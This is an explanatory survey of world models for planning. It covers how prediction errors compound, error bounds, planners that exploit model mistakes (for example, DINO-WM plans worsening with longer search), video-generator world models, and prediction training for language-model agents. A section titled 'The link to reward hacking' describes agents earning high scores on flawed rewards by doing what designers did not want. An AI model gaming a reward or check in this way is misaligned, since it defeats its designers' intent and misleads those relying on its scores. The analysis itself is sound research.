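*SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of world models for quadrotor drones, measures how much error comes from feeding a model's predictions back into it. The study divides the model's error in an ordinary rollout by its error when it receives the true state at each step. A ratio above 1 means that feeding predictions back in made them worse. Over long horizons, the ratio was lower for a model that predicted its own learned representation than for one that predicted the drone's state directly.

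Engineers can also slow the growth of prediction errors by taking fewer steps. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one model needed up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, and another did so in a single jump. The step-by-step model was more accurate up to about one second, and the single jump was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. Another method, in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), rescales the network's internal activations to limit how far the predicted state can move per step. Its distance from the starting point can then grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several such methods help but none eliminates the problem.

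Drift in the model's predictions doesn't affect the decision if it changes the predicted return of every action sequence by the same amount, because their ranking stays the same. It does harm when it inflates the predicted returns of some sequences more than others, since a planner that searches for the highest predicted return tends to select those sequences.

### Dynamics errors and reward errors

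The bounds above assumed that the agent knows the reward function. Agents that train in imagination usually have to learn it, so their estimates of return can also be wrong because they misjudge the reward. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separated the two sources of error. They let $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ be the largest one-step errors in the predicted reward and next state. For deterministic dynamics, the error in a policy's return is at most

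$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + C\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad C = \frac{(1+L_\pi)\,\gamma L_r}{1-\gamma G}, \qquad G = (1+L_\pi)\,L_f$$

The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action respond to small changes in their inputs. A reward error affects only the step where it occurs, so these errors just add up over the discounted steps. A dynamics error changes the next state and therefore the policy's next action, and both changes affect the state after that. The factor $G$ measures how much the state error grows per step. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, $L_f$ = 0.8, $L_\pi$ = 0.25 and $L_r$ = 1, the formula multiplies reward error by 10 and dynamics error by 112.5.

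The bound holds only if $\gamma G$ is below 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, differences in state can therefore grow by no more than about 1% per step, which excludes a pole balancing upright. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens beyond that limit.

The bound held in all 525 small test problems. In a few it was almost exact, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the real error. Like the simulation lemma, it is a worst-case guarantee and a poor estimate of the typical error.

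Reward error and dynamics error can also fall at different rates as training data increases. In a synthetic control problem, reward error fell in proportion to $N^{-0.96}$ and dynamics error in proportion to $N^{-0.11}$, where $N$ is the number of training samples. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by 89% but the dynamics error by only 22%. This may be because the model predicts a single number for the reward but many numbers for the next state. In simpler linear systems from the same study, both errors fell at about the same rate, close to $N^{-1}$, so the difference does not occur in every system.

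Timor and colleagues then used the bound to calculate how to divide a budget between dynamics data and reward data. With the worst-case constants, the resulting formula overstated the best ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples by a factor of nearly 2,000 on the linear systems. In a separate set of problems, they replaced those constants with measurements of how much the policy's value changed when they perturbed the dynamics or the reward. The predicted ratio was then typically within about 6% of the best one. Those measurements require evaluating the policy in perturbed versions of the model, which may be impractical for large systems.

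## What happens when a planner searches for the model's mistakes?

A world model's training error is an average over recorded data. A planner then uses the model to predict the outcomes of action sequences that may never have been tried, and executes the one with the best predicted outcome. Some of these sequences lead to states outside the recorded data, where the model has to extrapolate. A plan can also rank highest because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for it, which researchers call model exploitation.

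### Where the planner looks and what it picks

The cross-entropy method starts with random action sequences, while recorded data often come from demonstrations or a goal-directed policy. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) analyses this mismatch for a planner that searches over "skills", which are learned codes for short chunks of action. On the planner's first candidates, the model's one-step error is at most its error on the training skills plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the distribution of training skills and the one the planner samples from. The penalty is zero if the two distributions match. But the planner then refits its distribution to the best-scoring candidates, and the bound no longer applies directly.

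Picking the plan with the best predicted score also creates a bias. Suppose 100 plans all have a true score of 10, where lower is better, and the model's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the lowest predicted score will be about 7.5. With 10,000 plans it will be about 6.1, even though the model is just as accurate. Decision theorists call this bias the optimizer's curse. It does no harm here because the plans are equally good, but when plans differ, a bad plan with a large error in its favour can be chosen over a good plan that the model predicts correctly.

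*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if errors in the plans' predicted costs average zero, have a typical size $\sigma$ and don't depend on the true costs, the chosen plan costs on average at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ more than the best of the $N$ candidates. Going from 9,000 candidates to 36,000 raises this limit by only about 7%, while doubling $\sigma$ doubles it. The proof assumes a fixed set of candidates, but the cross-entropy method samples new ones each round around the previous round's best-scoring plans, including any that scored well because of an error.

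### The loss is at most twice the largest gap

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, proved a bound that needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Their planner, like the one in *Fast LeWorldModel*, receives its goal as an image. For a plan $u$, let $\hat D(u)$ be the predicted distance to the goal at the end of the plan, and $D(u)$ the distance the agent really ends up at. Both are distances between learned representations of images. The planner executes $\hat u$, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, while $u^*$ is the plan with the lowest true cost. Let $g$ be the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans the planner considers. Then

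$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \le 2g, \qquad g = \max_u |\hat D(u) - D(u)|$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. No gap exceeds $g$, so the true cost of the executed plan is at most its predicted cost plus $g$: $D(\hat u) \le \hat D(\hat u) + g$.
2. The planner chose the lowest predicted cost, so $\hat D(\hat u) \le \hat D(u^*)$.
3. The gap at the best plan is also at most $g$, so $\hat D(u^*) \le D(u^*) + g$. Putting the three together gives $D(\hat u) \le D(u^*) + 2g$.

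The loss can reach this limit. Suppose the best plan has a true cost of 2 and another plan has a true cost of 4, but the model predicts a cost of 3 for both. The planner may then pick the worse plan and lose 2, although no prediction is off by more than 1.

### Why the average error does not limit the gap

Suppose a model is exact in 99% of the recorded states and has a squared error of 1 in the rest. Its average squared error is 0.01. If the planner's candidates lead only to the remaining 1%, the model's average squared error on them is 1, which is 100 times as large. More generally, if the planner visits no kind of state more than $w$ times as often as it appears in the data, the model's average squared error on the visited states is at most $w$ times its training error. No such $w$ exists if the planner visits states that are missing from the data, and the model can be wrong by any amount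 in those states even if its training error is zero.

The proof shows that a low training error guarantees nothing about the model's accuracy in states outside the training data. You et al. infer that the correlation between training error and success must approach zero, but this doesn't follow, because networks that fit the data better might still tend to extrapolate better. Only experiments can show how often they do.

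The direction of the error also matters. Steps 1 and 3 of the proof use the gap at just two plans, and keeping track of the signs gives a more informative bound:

$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \le \underbrace{\hat D(u^*) - D(u^*)}_{\text{overestimate at the best plan}} + \underbrace{D(\hat u) - \hat D(\hat u)}_{\text{underestimate at the chosen plan}}$$

If the model underestimates the cost of a bad plan, the planner may choose it, but overestimating that cost only steers the planner away from a plan it should avoid anyway. You et al. call underestimates of a bad plan's cost "holes" and conclude that only underestimates do harm. Their own inequality contains an exception, because overestimating the cost of the best plan can make the planner reject it. That usually matters less, since many plans may be almost as good as the best and the model needs to be right about only one of them. A single large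 underestimate among thousands of candidates can determine which plan the planner chooses. Mean squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally.

### Tests on PushT and TwoRoom

In PushT, a common test task, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a given position and angle. You et al. trained three models for it that differed only in their random seed. The validation losses were close, at 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but the success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all their runs, validation loss had almost no rank correlation with success (0.024). They also scored how well each model's rollouts matched reality in the states that the planner's candidate plans reach. That score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success.

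The mismatch also appeared within a single training run. The version from epoch 10 had the lowest validation loss but succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 98% for the version from epoch 9.

This evidence is suggestive, but the experiment had only twelve runs (two tasks, two training methods and three seeds), so both correlations are imprecise. The three PushT losses lie within about 8% of their average, and differences that small might not predict success even if larger ones did. Choosing models by the second score also did no better than choosing them by their success rate. The score may still help to explain failures, but computing it requires knowing what really happens in the states the planner reaches, and anyone who can find that out can usually measure success directly.

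On PushT, models trained on their own multi-step rollouts succeeded 91.3% of the time on average, against 84.7% for one-step training. Much of the difference comes from the one-step seed that reached only 78%. Still, the result fits poorly with the theory of You et al., who argue that multi-step training should not improve control because the rollouts still start from recorded trajectories, and the errors a planner exploits lie elsewhere. On TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms through a door, both methods reached about 88%.

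Small artificial systems gave cleaner evidence because the researchers could control whether actions led outside the region covered by data. Two of these systems had almost the same model error inside that region, 0.63 and 0.64. The planner lost nothing in the system where actions stayed inside the region, but it lost 11.9 in the one where they could leave it. The theory correctly predicted when losses would occur but greatly overstated their size, with an upper limit of 564 for the second system.

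Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of LeWorldModel, a world model that predicts learned representations of images, on TwoRoom. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of about seven, a much wider range than in the PushT runs. The distance to the goal turned out to matter:

| One-step accuracy | Success, goal 25 frames ahead | Success, goal 100 frames ahead |
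|---|---|---|
| Highest | 94% | 26% |
| Middle | 84% | 14% |
| Lowest | 78% | 80% |

The more accurate models did better at reaching nearby goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best at reaching distant ones. For distant goals, the other two models left the agent farther from the goal on average than random actions did. Each model had a single seed. The 50 episodes are enough to establish the large differences for distant goals, but not the smaller ones for nearby goals. Success rates were also sensitive to small changes in a model. Updating the stored statistics of one model's normalisation layer changed its loss by less than 2% but changed the outcome of seven of the 50 episodes.

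### When a longer search finds a worse plan

These comparisons show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but they don't show a planner exploiting an error. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed such exploitation directly in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by executing the planner's current plan after every round of its search, always from the same starting point. They used LeWorldModel and two other publicly released models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which also predict learned features of images.

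The clearest case was planning with DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method on Wall, another task with two rooms and a door. The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved.

The researchers traced much of this to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates and reached a normal validation loss, but its position predictions underestimated the agent's movement by half. The planner's search settled on oversized actions that exploited this underestimate. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded on 82% of the problems.

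One safeguard is to keep every action within the range of the training data. On Wall, this reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, it made no difference, because only 3% of the actions were out of range to begin with. There, the model mispredicted the results of sequences of individually ordinary actions.

The model's own output didn't reveal the failures either. Among problems the search had already solved, the predicted cost was about as low for plans that failed as for plans that worked. The predicted end states also looked realistic. On Wall, all but one of the end states predicted for failing plans were as close to the training data as real images are.

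Checking each plan against its own prediction did help. The models predict one state for every five actions. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from two consecutive states the sum of the five actions between them. If the sum of the plan's actions differed from this estimate, the planner penalized the plan. With this check, success on Wall rose from 39% to 76% without any change to the world model.

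Exploitation was far from universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six it failed at most 8%. These are some of the results for the cross-entropy method:

| World model | Task | Solved at some point | Failed by the final plan | Share lost |
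|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | 46 | 0 | 0% |

Standard evaluations can hide the problem. The usual protocol for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans get worse, then lets the agent plan again. Under that protocol, the unmodified planner succeeded 88% of the time after two plans, compared with 89% for the planner with the check.

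### Missed plans and overrated plans

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan, even if the model is accurate. Jia and colleagues separated search failures from model errors using tasks with a known solution. They computed the planner's predicted cost for that solution and compared it with the predicted costs of candidate plans. If the solution's was lower than all of them, the search had missed a plan that the planner would have chosen. Otherwise, the model had predicted an equal or lower cost for at least one candidate.

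On PushT, most failures came from the search. DINO-WM's planner failed in 34 of 96 test episodes, and in 29 of those failures the known solution had a lower predicted cost than anything the planner had tried. The same was true of 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 failures. This makes it less likely that holes explain the PushT results of You and colleagues. However, they trained their own models, so exploitation may have been more common in their experiments, and they did not count how often it happened.

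On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the model's predictions caused the failures. In all 67 of DINO-WM's failures, some candidate plan scored at least as well as the known solution. The measure of distance to the goal worked well on real outcomes, where a random successful plan had a lower cost than a random failed plan 94% of the time. On predicted outcomes, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

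The two causes need different remedies. When Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger, DINO-WM's successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

Most of these comparisons are between different tasks, so something other than model error could explain them. To rule that out, the researchers kept the PushT task the same and degraded only the model, by storing its prediction network at lower numerical precision. Model error accounted for 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits, and 100% at 3 bits. Increasing the model's error was enough to change the failures from missed plans to overrated ones.

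On Metaworld, control could even be better without the model. Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 recorded action sequences that began and ended near the right positions. Executing the average of these sequences solved 127 of 168 new tasks, whereas using the model to choose among them solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. However, the retrieval relied on knowing where the robot's hand should end up. Without that information, the average solved only 13.

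### Is exploitation unavoidable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines exploitation in terms of how a model ranks policies. A model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one earns more in reality and the other earns more in the model. In the bridge example, Model A is exploitable because it ranks the bridge above the road. Model B is not, because taking the road more often earns more both in Model B and in reality.

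When a task involves more than one decision, almost every imperfect model is exploitable. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains some policy and all slight variations of it. For such a set, a model is not exploitable only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as their real returns or gives them all the same return.

The proof uses small changes to a policy's probabilities. If the direction that raises the true return fastest differs from the direction that raises the model's return fastest, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the two directions agree everywhere, the rankings are identical.

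A reversal does not always stop a planner from finding the best policy. Suppose an agent faces two separate choices. The better option is really worth 2 extra points at the first choice and 1 at the second, but in the model it is worth 1 at each. The model is still right about which option is better both times, so a planner that uses it to search for the best policy will find it. Now take a policy that picks options at random, and change it so that the probability of choosing the better option is 0.1 higher at the first choice and 0.15 lower at the second. The true return rises by 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, while the model's return falls by 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the model is exploitable.

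Restricting the agent to good policies limits the harm from reversals but does not eliminate them, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within a chosen margin of the best. If every policy in the set is within 1 point of the best true return, a reversal within the set can lower the true return by at most 1 point.

### The link to reward hacking

The definition of exploitation adapts one that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score on a flawed reward function by doing something its designers did not want. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The adapted definition replaces the reward functions with transition models, and a single theorem about reversed rankings covers both definitions.

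Every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. Suppose a model ranks policy A above policy B, but B is better in the real environment. We can keep the real environment and define a new reward that scores each state-action pair by how much more often A visits it than B does. This reward also ranks A above B, so a flawed reward can produce the same mistake as a flawed model.

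The converse is false. Suppose one reward function rewards only pressing a red button and another rewards only pressing a blue one. The two functions rank the policies "always red" and "always blue" in opposite orders. But no error in the model's predictions of what the buttons lead to can reverse either ranking, because neither reward depends on the state.

The theories also differ for finite sets of policies, which matter in practice because a planner compares a finite number of candidates. Under mild conditions, a reward function always has an imperfect substitute that never reverses a ranking within the set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions do not guarantee such a substitute for a transition model. But exploitation cannot occur in the paper's counterexample, because all possible models rank the three available policies identically. The counterexample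 therefore doesn't show how common exploitation is in finite sets.

### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the safe horizon described earlier rules out only those that exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$ both in reality and in the model. For such a reversal, the model's errors about the two policies' returns must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them must exceed $\varepsilon$. Setting the tighter form of the simulation lemma equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for the horizon gives the safe limit for a per-step error of $\delta$:

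$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. Planning twice as far ahead with the same tolerance requires a model with a quarter of the error.

The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. The limiting case resembles Lobel and Parr's, in which a 1% chance per step of falling into a dead end lowered a value from 100 to 50.25. In the limiting case, one action carries that risk and another is safe, but the model swaps them, so an agent that plans with it picks the risky one.

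Most errors do far less damage than the theory allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the theory with reversals in a three-state environment with a horizon of 10 steps, where no policy can earn more than 10. A computer search over random models found two that reverse rankings. One had a per-step error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, although the theory allows up to 8.79. The other had a smaller error of 0.64 but a larger reversal of 4.35.

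Whether a planner ever comes across a reversed pair depends on the task and on how the planner searches, and the theorem does not cover this either. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, the search with DINO-WM found a working plan for 46 PushT problems and still had a working plan for all 46 when it ended.

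## Does the gap appear in video models and language-model agents?

Video generators tend to be more useful to an agent when their clips match reality more closely, but better-looking clips do not reliably make them more useful. Extra training in prediction can more than double the success rate of agents built on language models. In a controlled test from 2026, however, most of that improvement remained when the model trained on the wrong observations or on random rewards.

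### Video generators in a closed loop

Some video generators can take a photograph of a room and a command such as "move forward" and render what a camera would see next. In 2023 the VP2 benchmark judged video predictors by how well a planner could use them to control a simulated robot. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, applied the idea to large general-purpose generators and a wider range of tasks. Their tests run in a closed loop, meaning that the agent's actions determine what it sees next. At each decision the agent goes through these steps:

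1. A policy proposes a few short plans. In most tests this policy is a vision-language model, a network that reads both images and text.
2. A converter turns each plan into whatever input the generator accepts, such as a text prompt, a camera path or a list of low-level actions.
3. The generator renders a video of what each plan would lead to.
4. A second policy scores the videos. The agent carries out some or all of the best plan, looks at the result and starts again.

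In the recognition task, the agent has to name an object that is mostly hidden or visible only from an extreme angle, and it can move to get a better view. In the navigation task, it has to find the spot where someone took a given photograph. The other two tasks are answering questions about a home after exploring it and moving objects with a robot arm. The researchers tested generators such as Wan2.1, Stable Video Diffusion (SVD) and Runway Gen4 as released. They also fine-tuned several of them on recorded actions and the views that followed. With the vision-language model proposing the plans, the results were:

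| Task | No world model | Generators as released | Fine-tuned generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (551 episodes) | 50.3% | 55.4–64.8% | 56.3–62.6% |
| Navigation (144 episodes) | 35.4% | 36.1–43.1% | 38.9–46.5% |
| Question answering (184 questions, score) | 45.7 | 45.7–47.2 | 46.4–48.6 |
| Robot arm (200 episodes) | 44.5% | 44.0–44.5% | 45.0–46.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report that world models help on all four tasks. The benefit is doubtful for the robot arm, because without fine-tuning no generator beat the baseline, and the best fine-tuned one solved only about four more episodes out of 200. The generators rendered contact between objects poorly. The same fine-tuned model did help a weaker policy, whose success rate rose from 24.0% to 44.7%.

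### Good-looking video and accurate video

The researchers measured visual quality by averaging two automatic scores trained to match human preferences in images. Neither a high score nor a large model guaranteed success at recognition. Hunyuan, with 13 billion parameters, and SVD, with 1.5 billion, both led to a success rate of 57.7%.

A measure that the researchers call controllability tracked success better. They define it as agreement between the intended actions and the motion in the video, but they compute it with a standard measure of how different the predicted frames look from the real ones. A generator that matched every action but drew the wrong furniture would score badly. The measure is therefore closer to prediction accuracy, and the finding is that accurate video helps the agent more than attractive video does. This is a reason not to judge world models by how good their video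 looks, but it is weak evidence for objective mismatch, because more accurate video tended to go with better control.

The correlation also has several possible causes. The fine-tuned generators took low-level actions and a panoramic view as input, while most of the others took text prompts. For SVD, the panorama may explain the whole improvement in recognition. SVD's success rate was 57.7% as released, 57.9% after fine-tuning with an ordinary front view, and 61.0% after fine-tuning with panoramas. Wan2.1, however, improved from 58.3% to 62.3% after fine-tuning with the front view alone. Runway Gen4 had the highest recognition rate, 64.8%, with text prompts and no fine-tuning.

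Increasing the fine-tuning data from 400 to 80,000 examples raised the recognition rate from 56.8% to 61.0% with SVD and from 60.3% to 63.3% with Wan2.1. With SVD, the rate also rose from 53.4% to 61.0% as the average number of simulated futures per episode increased from 3 to 11. On Wall, by contrast, a longer search with DINO-WM found worse plans. The difference in scale probably matters, because the recognition agent compares only two plans at each decision, which limits model exploitation. The agent also uses the rendered clips as extra views of the hidden object, so some of the gain does not come from choosing actions.

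### Plausible, controllable and actionable predictions

A video can look right and still be useless for a decision. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey, distinguish three increasingly demanding properties of a world model. For a robot that has to push a cup, they would mean the following:

- The model is plausible if its predictions fit what the robot has seen and respect the structure of the scene. The cup keeps its shape and does not sink through the table.
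- It is controllable if, from the same starting state, changing the action changes the prediction in the way it would change reality. A push to the left moves the cup left, and a harder push moves it further.
- It is actionable if the robot does measurably better with the predictions than without them, using the same decision procedure and the same computing budget.

The last condition has a simple formal version. Let $D$ be the decision procedure, $h$ the history so far, $p_\theta$ the world model and $U$ a measure of success. The model is actionable if using it changes the decision and

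$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(D(h, p_\theta))\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[U(D(h, \varnothing))\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the procedure runs without the model.

A model trained on robot data can be plausible without being controllable, because the skilled operators who collect the data choose actions that suit the scene. The network can then often predict the outcome from the scene alone and ignore the action. An engineer can test for this by feeding the model shuffled or wrong actions. If its predictions stay just as accurate, it was not using the actions. *World-in-World*'s controllability score does not include this test, but Zhang and colleagues did see this failure in generators that sometimes ignored a command in an unfamiliar setting and rendered a believable but wrong continuation.

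A controllable model may still not be actionable, because it may be too slow or wrong about the small difference that determines which of two actions is better, as Model A was about the bridge. Wang, Cheng and colleagues list newer benchmarks that test the two properties separately, including MiraBench for controllability and WorldArena and WorldGym for actionability.

*World-in-World* comes close to the test for actionability, although its agents use more computation with a generator than without one. Comparing an agent with and without its model works when the model is a separate component. If prediction training changes the agent's own network, the agent may improve for reasons unrelated to prediction. A fair comparison then needs an agent that received similar training without the correct information.

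### Teaching a language model to predict

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, writes out some reasoning and then issues a command. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* that such agents often fail because they do not anticipate the consequences of their commands. Their method trains the agent's own network to predict the next observation. After this training, the network still acts without a planner or rollouts, so what it has learned about the environment can help only by changing which commands it writes.

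For each recorded situation and command, the network generates a group of predictions. A second network converts each prediction and the actual next observation into vectors that represent their meaning. A prediction gets a reward of 1 if its vector is close enough to the actual observation's vector, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes the predictions that scored above their group's average more probable and the rest less probable.

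The main test was ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, such as finding a knife and putting it on a side table. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. Prediction training raised its success rate from 13.0% to 32.6%, without any reward for completing tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, a related model improved from 31.9% to 38.8%.

The predictions also improved. Two annotators, who did not know which model had written each prediction, checked whether it contained everything critical to the task. On ALFWorld, the share of predictions that passed this check rose from 11% to 67%. Yu and colleagues then trained the agent with rewards for completing tasks, and it reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for an agent trained with only those rewards.

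To check whether the gain came from learning about the environment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same data but rewarded any prediction in the right format. Its success rate rose only to 15.1%. They concluded that exposure to the data and better formatting could not explain the gain.

A more familiar mismatch appeared when another copy of the agent was trained on the same transitions by ordinary likelihood, learning to reproduce the next observation word for word. Its success rate fell from 13.0% to 2.8%. Exact wording matters little for an agent. This training also damaged other abilities, lowering the score on a test of general knowledge by 10 points, compared with 2 for the reward-based method. The damage was mostly reversible, because later training with task rewards raised the agent's success rate to 80.4%.

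### True targets, wrong targets and coin flips

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues repeated the reward-based training with stricter controls. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 ALFWorld transitions, and trained three versions that differed only in the reward:

- With true targets, a prediction earned a reward for matching what really happened next.
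- With mismatched targets, it earned a reward for matching a real observation taken from a different transition.
- With coin flips, each prediction had an even chance of earning a reward, whatever it contained.

The researchers used another language model to check whether each version correctly predicted the effects of actions in 1,200 new transitions. They also ran each version 64 times on every task, and report the average success of a single attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once. The prompt listed the commands available at each step in one setting, and described only the types of command in the other, where the agent had to fill in the details.

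| Training | Prediction accuracy | One attempt, listed | 64 attempts, listed | One attempt, unlisted | 64 attempts, unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% | 0.02% | 1.09% |
| True targets | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% | 8.95% | 52.92% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% | 14.52% | 70.80% |
| Coin flips | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% | 14.34% | 74.09% |

When the commands were listed, training on true targets roughly reproduced the results of Yu and colleagues. Training on mismatched targets made the model predict worse than it had before training, but its success rate on single attempts still tripled. That improvement was 89% as large as the one from true targets, and the coin-flip version's was 73% as large. When the commands were not listed, the version trained on true targets did worst of the three on both measures.

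Results were similar in a second environment, ScienceWorld. Training on true targets raised prediction accuracy from 37% to 72%. Single-attempt success was close to zero for every version, with true targets the highest at 1.7%. Of 200 tasks, the untrained model solved 19 within 64 attempts, compared with 23 after training on true targets, 29 with mismatched targets and 32 with coin flips.

The paper also tests a training method without rewards, in which the model imitates a frozen copy of itself that can see the next observation. On ALFWorld with listed commands, the model succeeded on 29.3% of single attempts when the copy saw the true observation during training, and on 26.7% when the copy saw a mismatched one.

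If the agents did not need correct predictions, something else about the training must have helped them. All three versions wrote far fewer commands that failed. With the list, the share of steps without a valid action fell from 63% to between 14% and 19.5%. The untrained agent spent a quarter of its steps repeating the same cycle of observations and actions, while the trained ones spent 2% to 3%. The trained agents also considered more alternatives in their reasoning, but the counts are rough. A manual check confirmed only 40 of 60 cases that the automatic judge had labelled as a change of mind.

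The true-target version had learned more about the environment. At 710 fixed decision points, it favoured the real next observation over a wrong one much more strongly than the mismatched version did. But after writing out their reasoning, the two versions chose similar actions.

### How much did correct content contribute?

Counting a task as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds rewards variety, but most users need an agent that succeeds the first time. On single attempts with listed commands, true targets beat mismatched ones by 2.75 points and coin flips by 6.89. The advantage over mismatched targets disappeared by the eighth attempt. Che and colleagues conclude that correct content mainly makes an agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

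Another test suggests that it contributes more than 2.75 points. The researchers computed the rewards from true targets as usual, then shuffled them among the predictions in each group, so that a good prediction could receive a bad one's score. Single-attempt success fell from 37.30% to 28.43%, a drop of 8.87 points, or about a third of the total improvement. With mismatched targets, the same shuffling lowered success by only 2.82 points. Success fell in that case even though prediction accuracy rose from 27% to 50%.

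Neither control removes all knowledge of the environment. Mismatched targets are real ALFWorld observations, so they contain typical objects, places and phrases. Coin flips contain no information, but training on them still raised prediction accuracy by 7 points, compared with 11 for true targets. The training evidently brought out some knowledge of household scenes that the model already contained but its earlier answers hadn't shown. Because the coin-flip version ended up predicting almost as well as the true-target version, comparing the two reveals little about the effect of accuracy. The mismatched version is the better test because its accuracy was far lower.

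The coin-flip result is hard to reconcile with the format-only control of Yu and colleagues, in which the agent did little better than an untrained one. One possible explanation is that GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. If nearly every prediction already had the right format, nearly every reward was the same and the network hardly changed. Coin-flip rewards almost always differ within a group, so the network trained on them kept changing. If this is right, the format-only agent barely improved because it received little effective training, and the control does not show that correct content was necessary.

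Che and colleagues ended their experiments after prediction training, so they did not test whether an agent trained on coin flips would also do better once it received task rewards, as the agent trained on true observations did in the original work. It might, because an agent needs some successes to learn from task rewards, and the coin-flip agent solved at least as many tasks within 64 attempts. However, in a study of Rubik's cubes, models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training.

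The smaller differences should also be read with caution. The published confidence intervals cover variation between tasks, and each version appears to come from a single training run. In the PushT experiments of You and colleagues, changing only the random seed changed success by up to 14 points. Those models were very different, but variation even a quarter as large would exceed a gap of 2.75 points. The jump from 11% to over 30% in all three versions is much too large for seed variation to explain.

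### Do random rewards work only on Qwen models?

Che and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which respond unusually well to random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on a standard test by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Most Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards.

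Shao and colleagues propose that training amplified a habit the model already had. Before training, the model reasoned in Python-style code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with spurious rewards, over 90% of answers contained code. GRPO cuts off updates that change an answer's probability too much at once, and they argue that this cut-off favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are noise.

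Other researchers dispute this. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes evidence that the test problems were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. On a new test that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Memorised answers seem a less likely explanation in ALFWorld, where the agent has to search for objects and react to what it finds.

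The effect is probably not limited to Qwen. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help beyond contaminated tests, and the review credits them with finding gains in other model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later. The two versions responded differently when given the same answers and the same random rewards. The choice of training problems also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), random rewards on a broad range of prompts sharply reduced a model's abilities.

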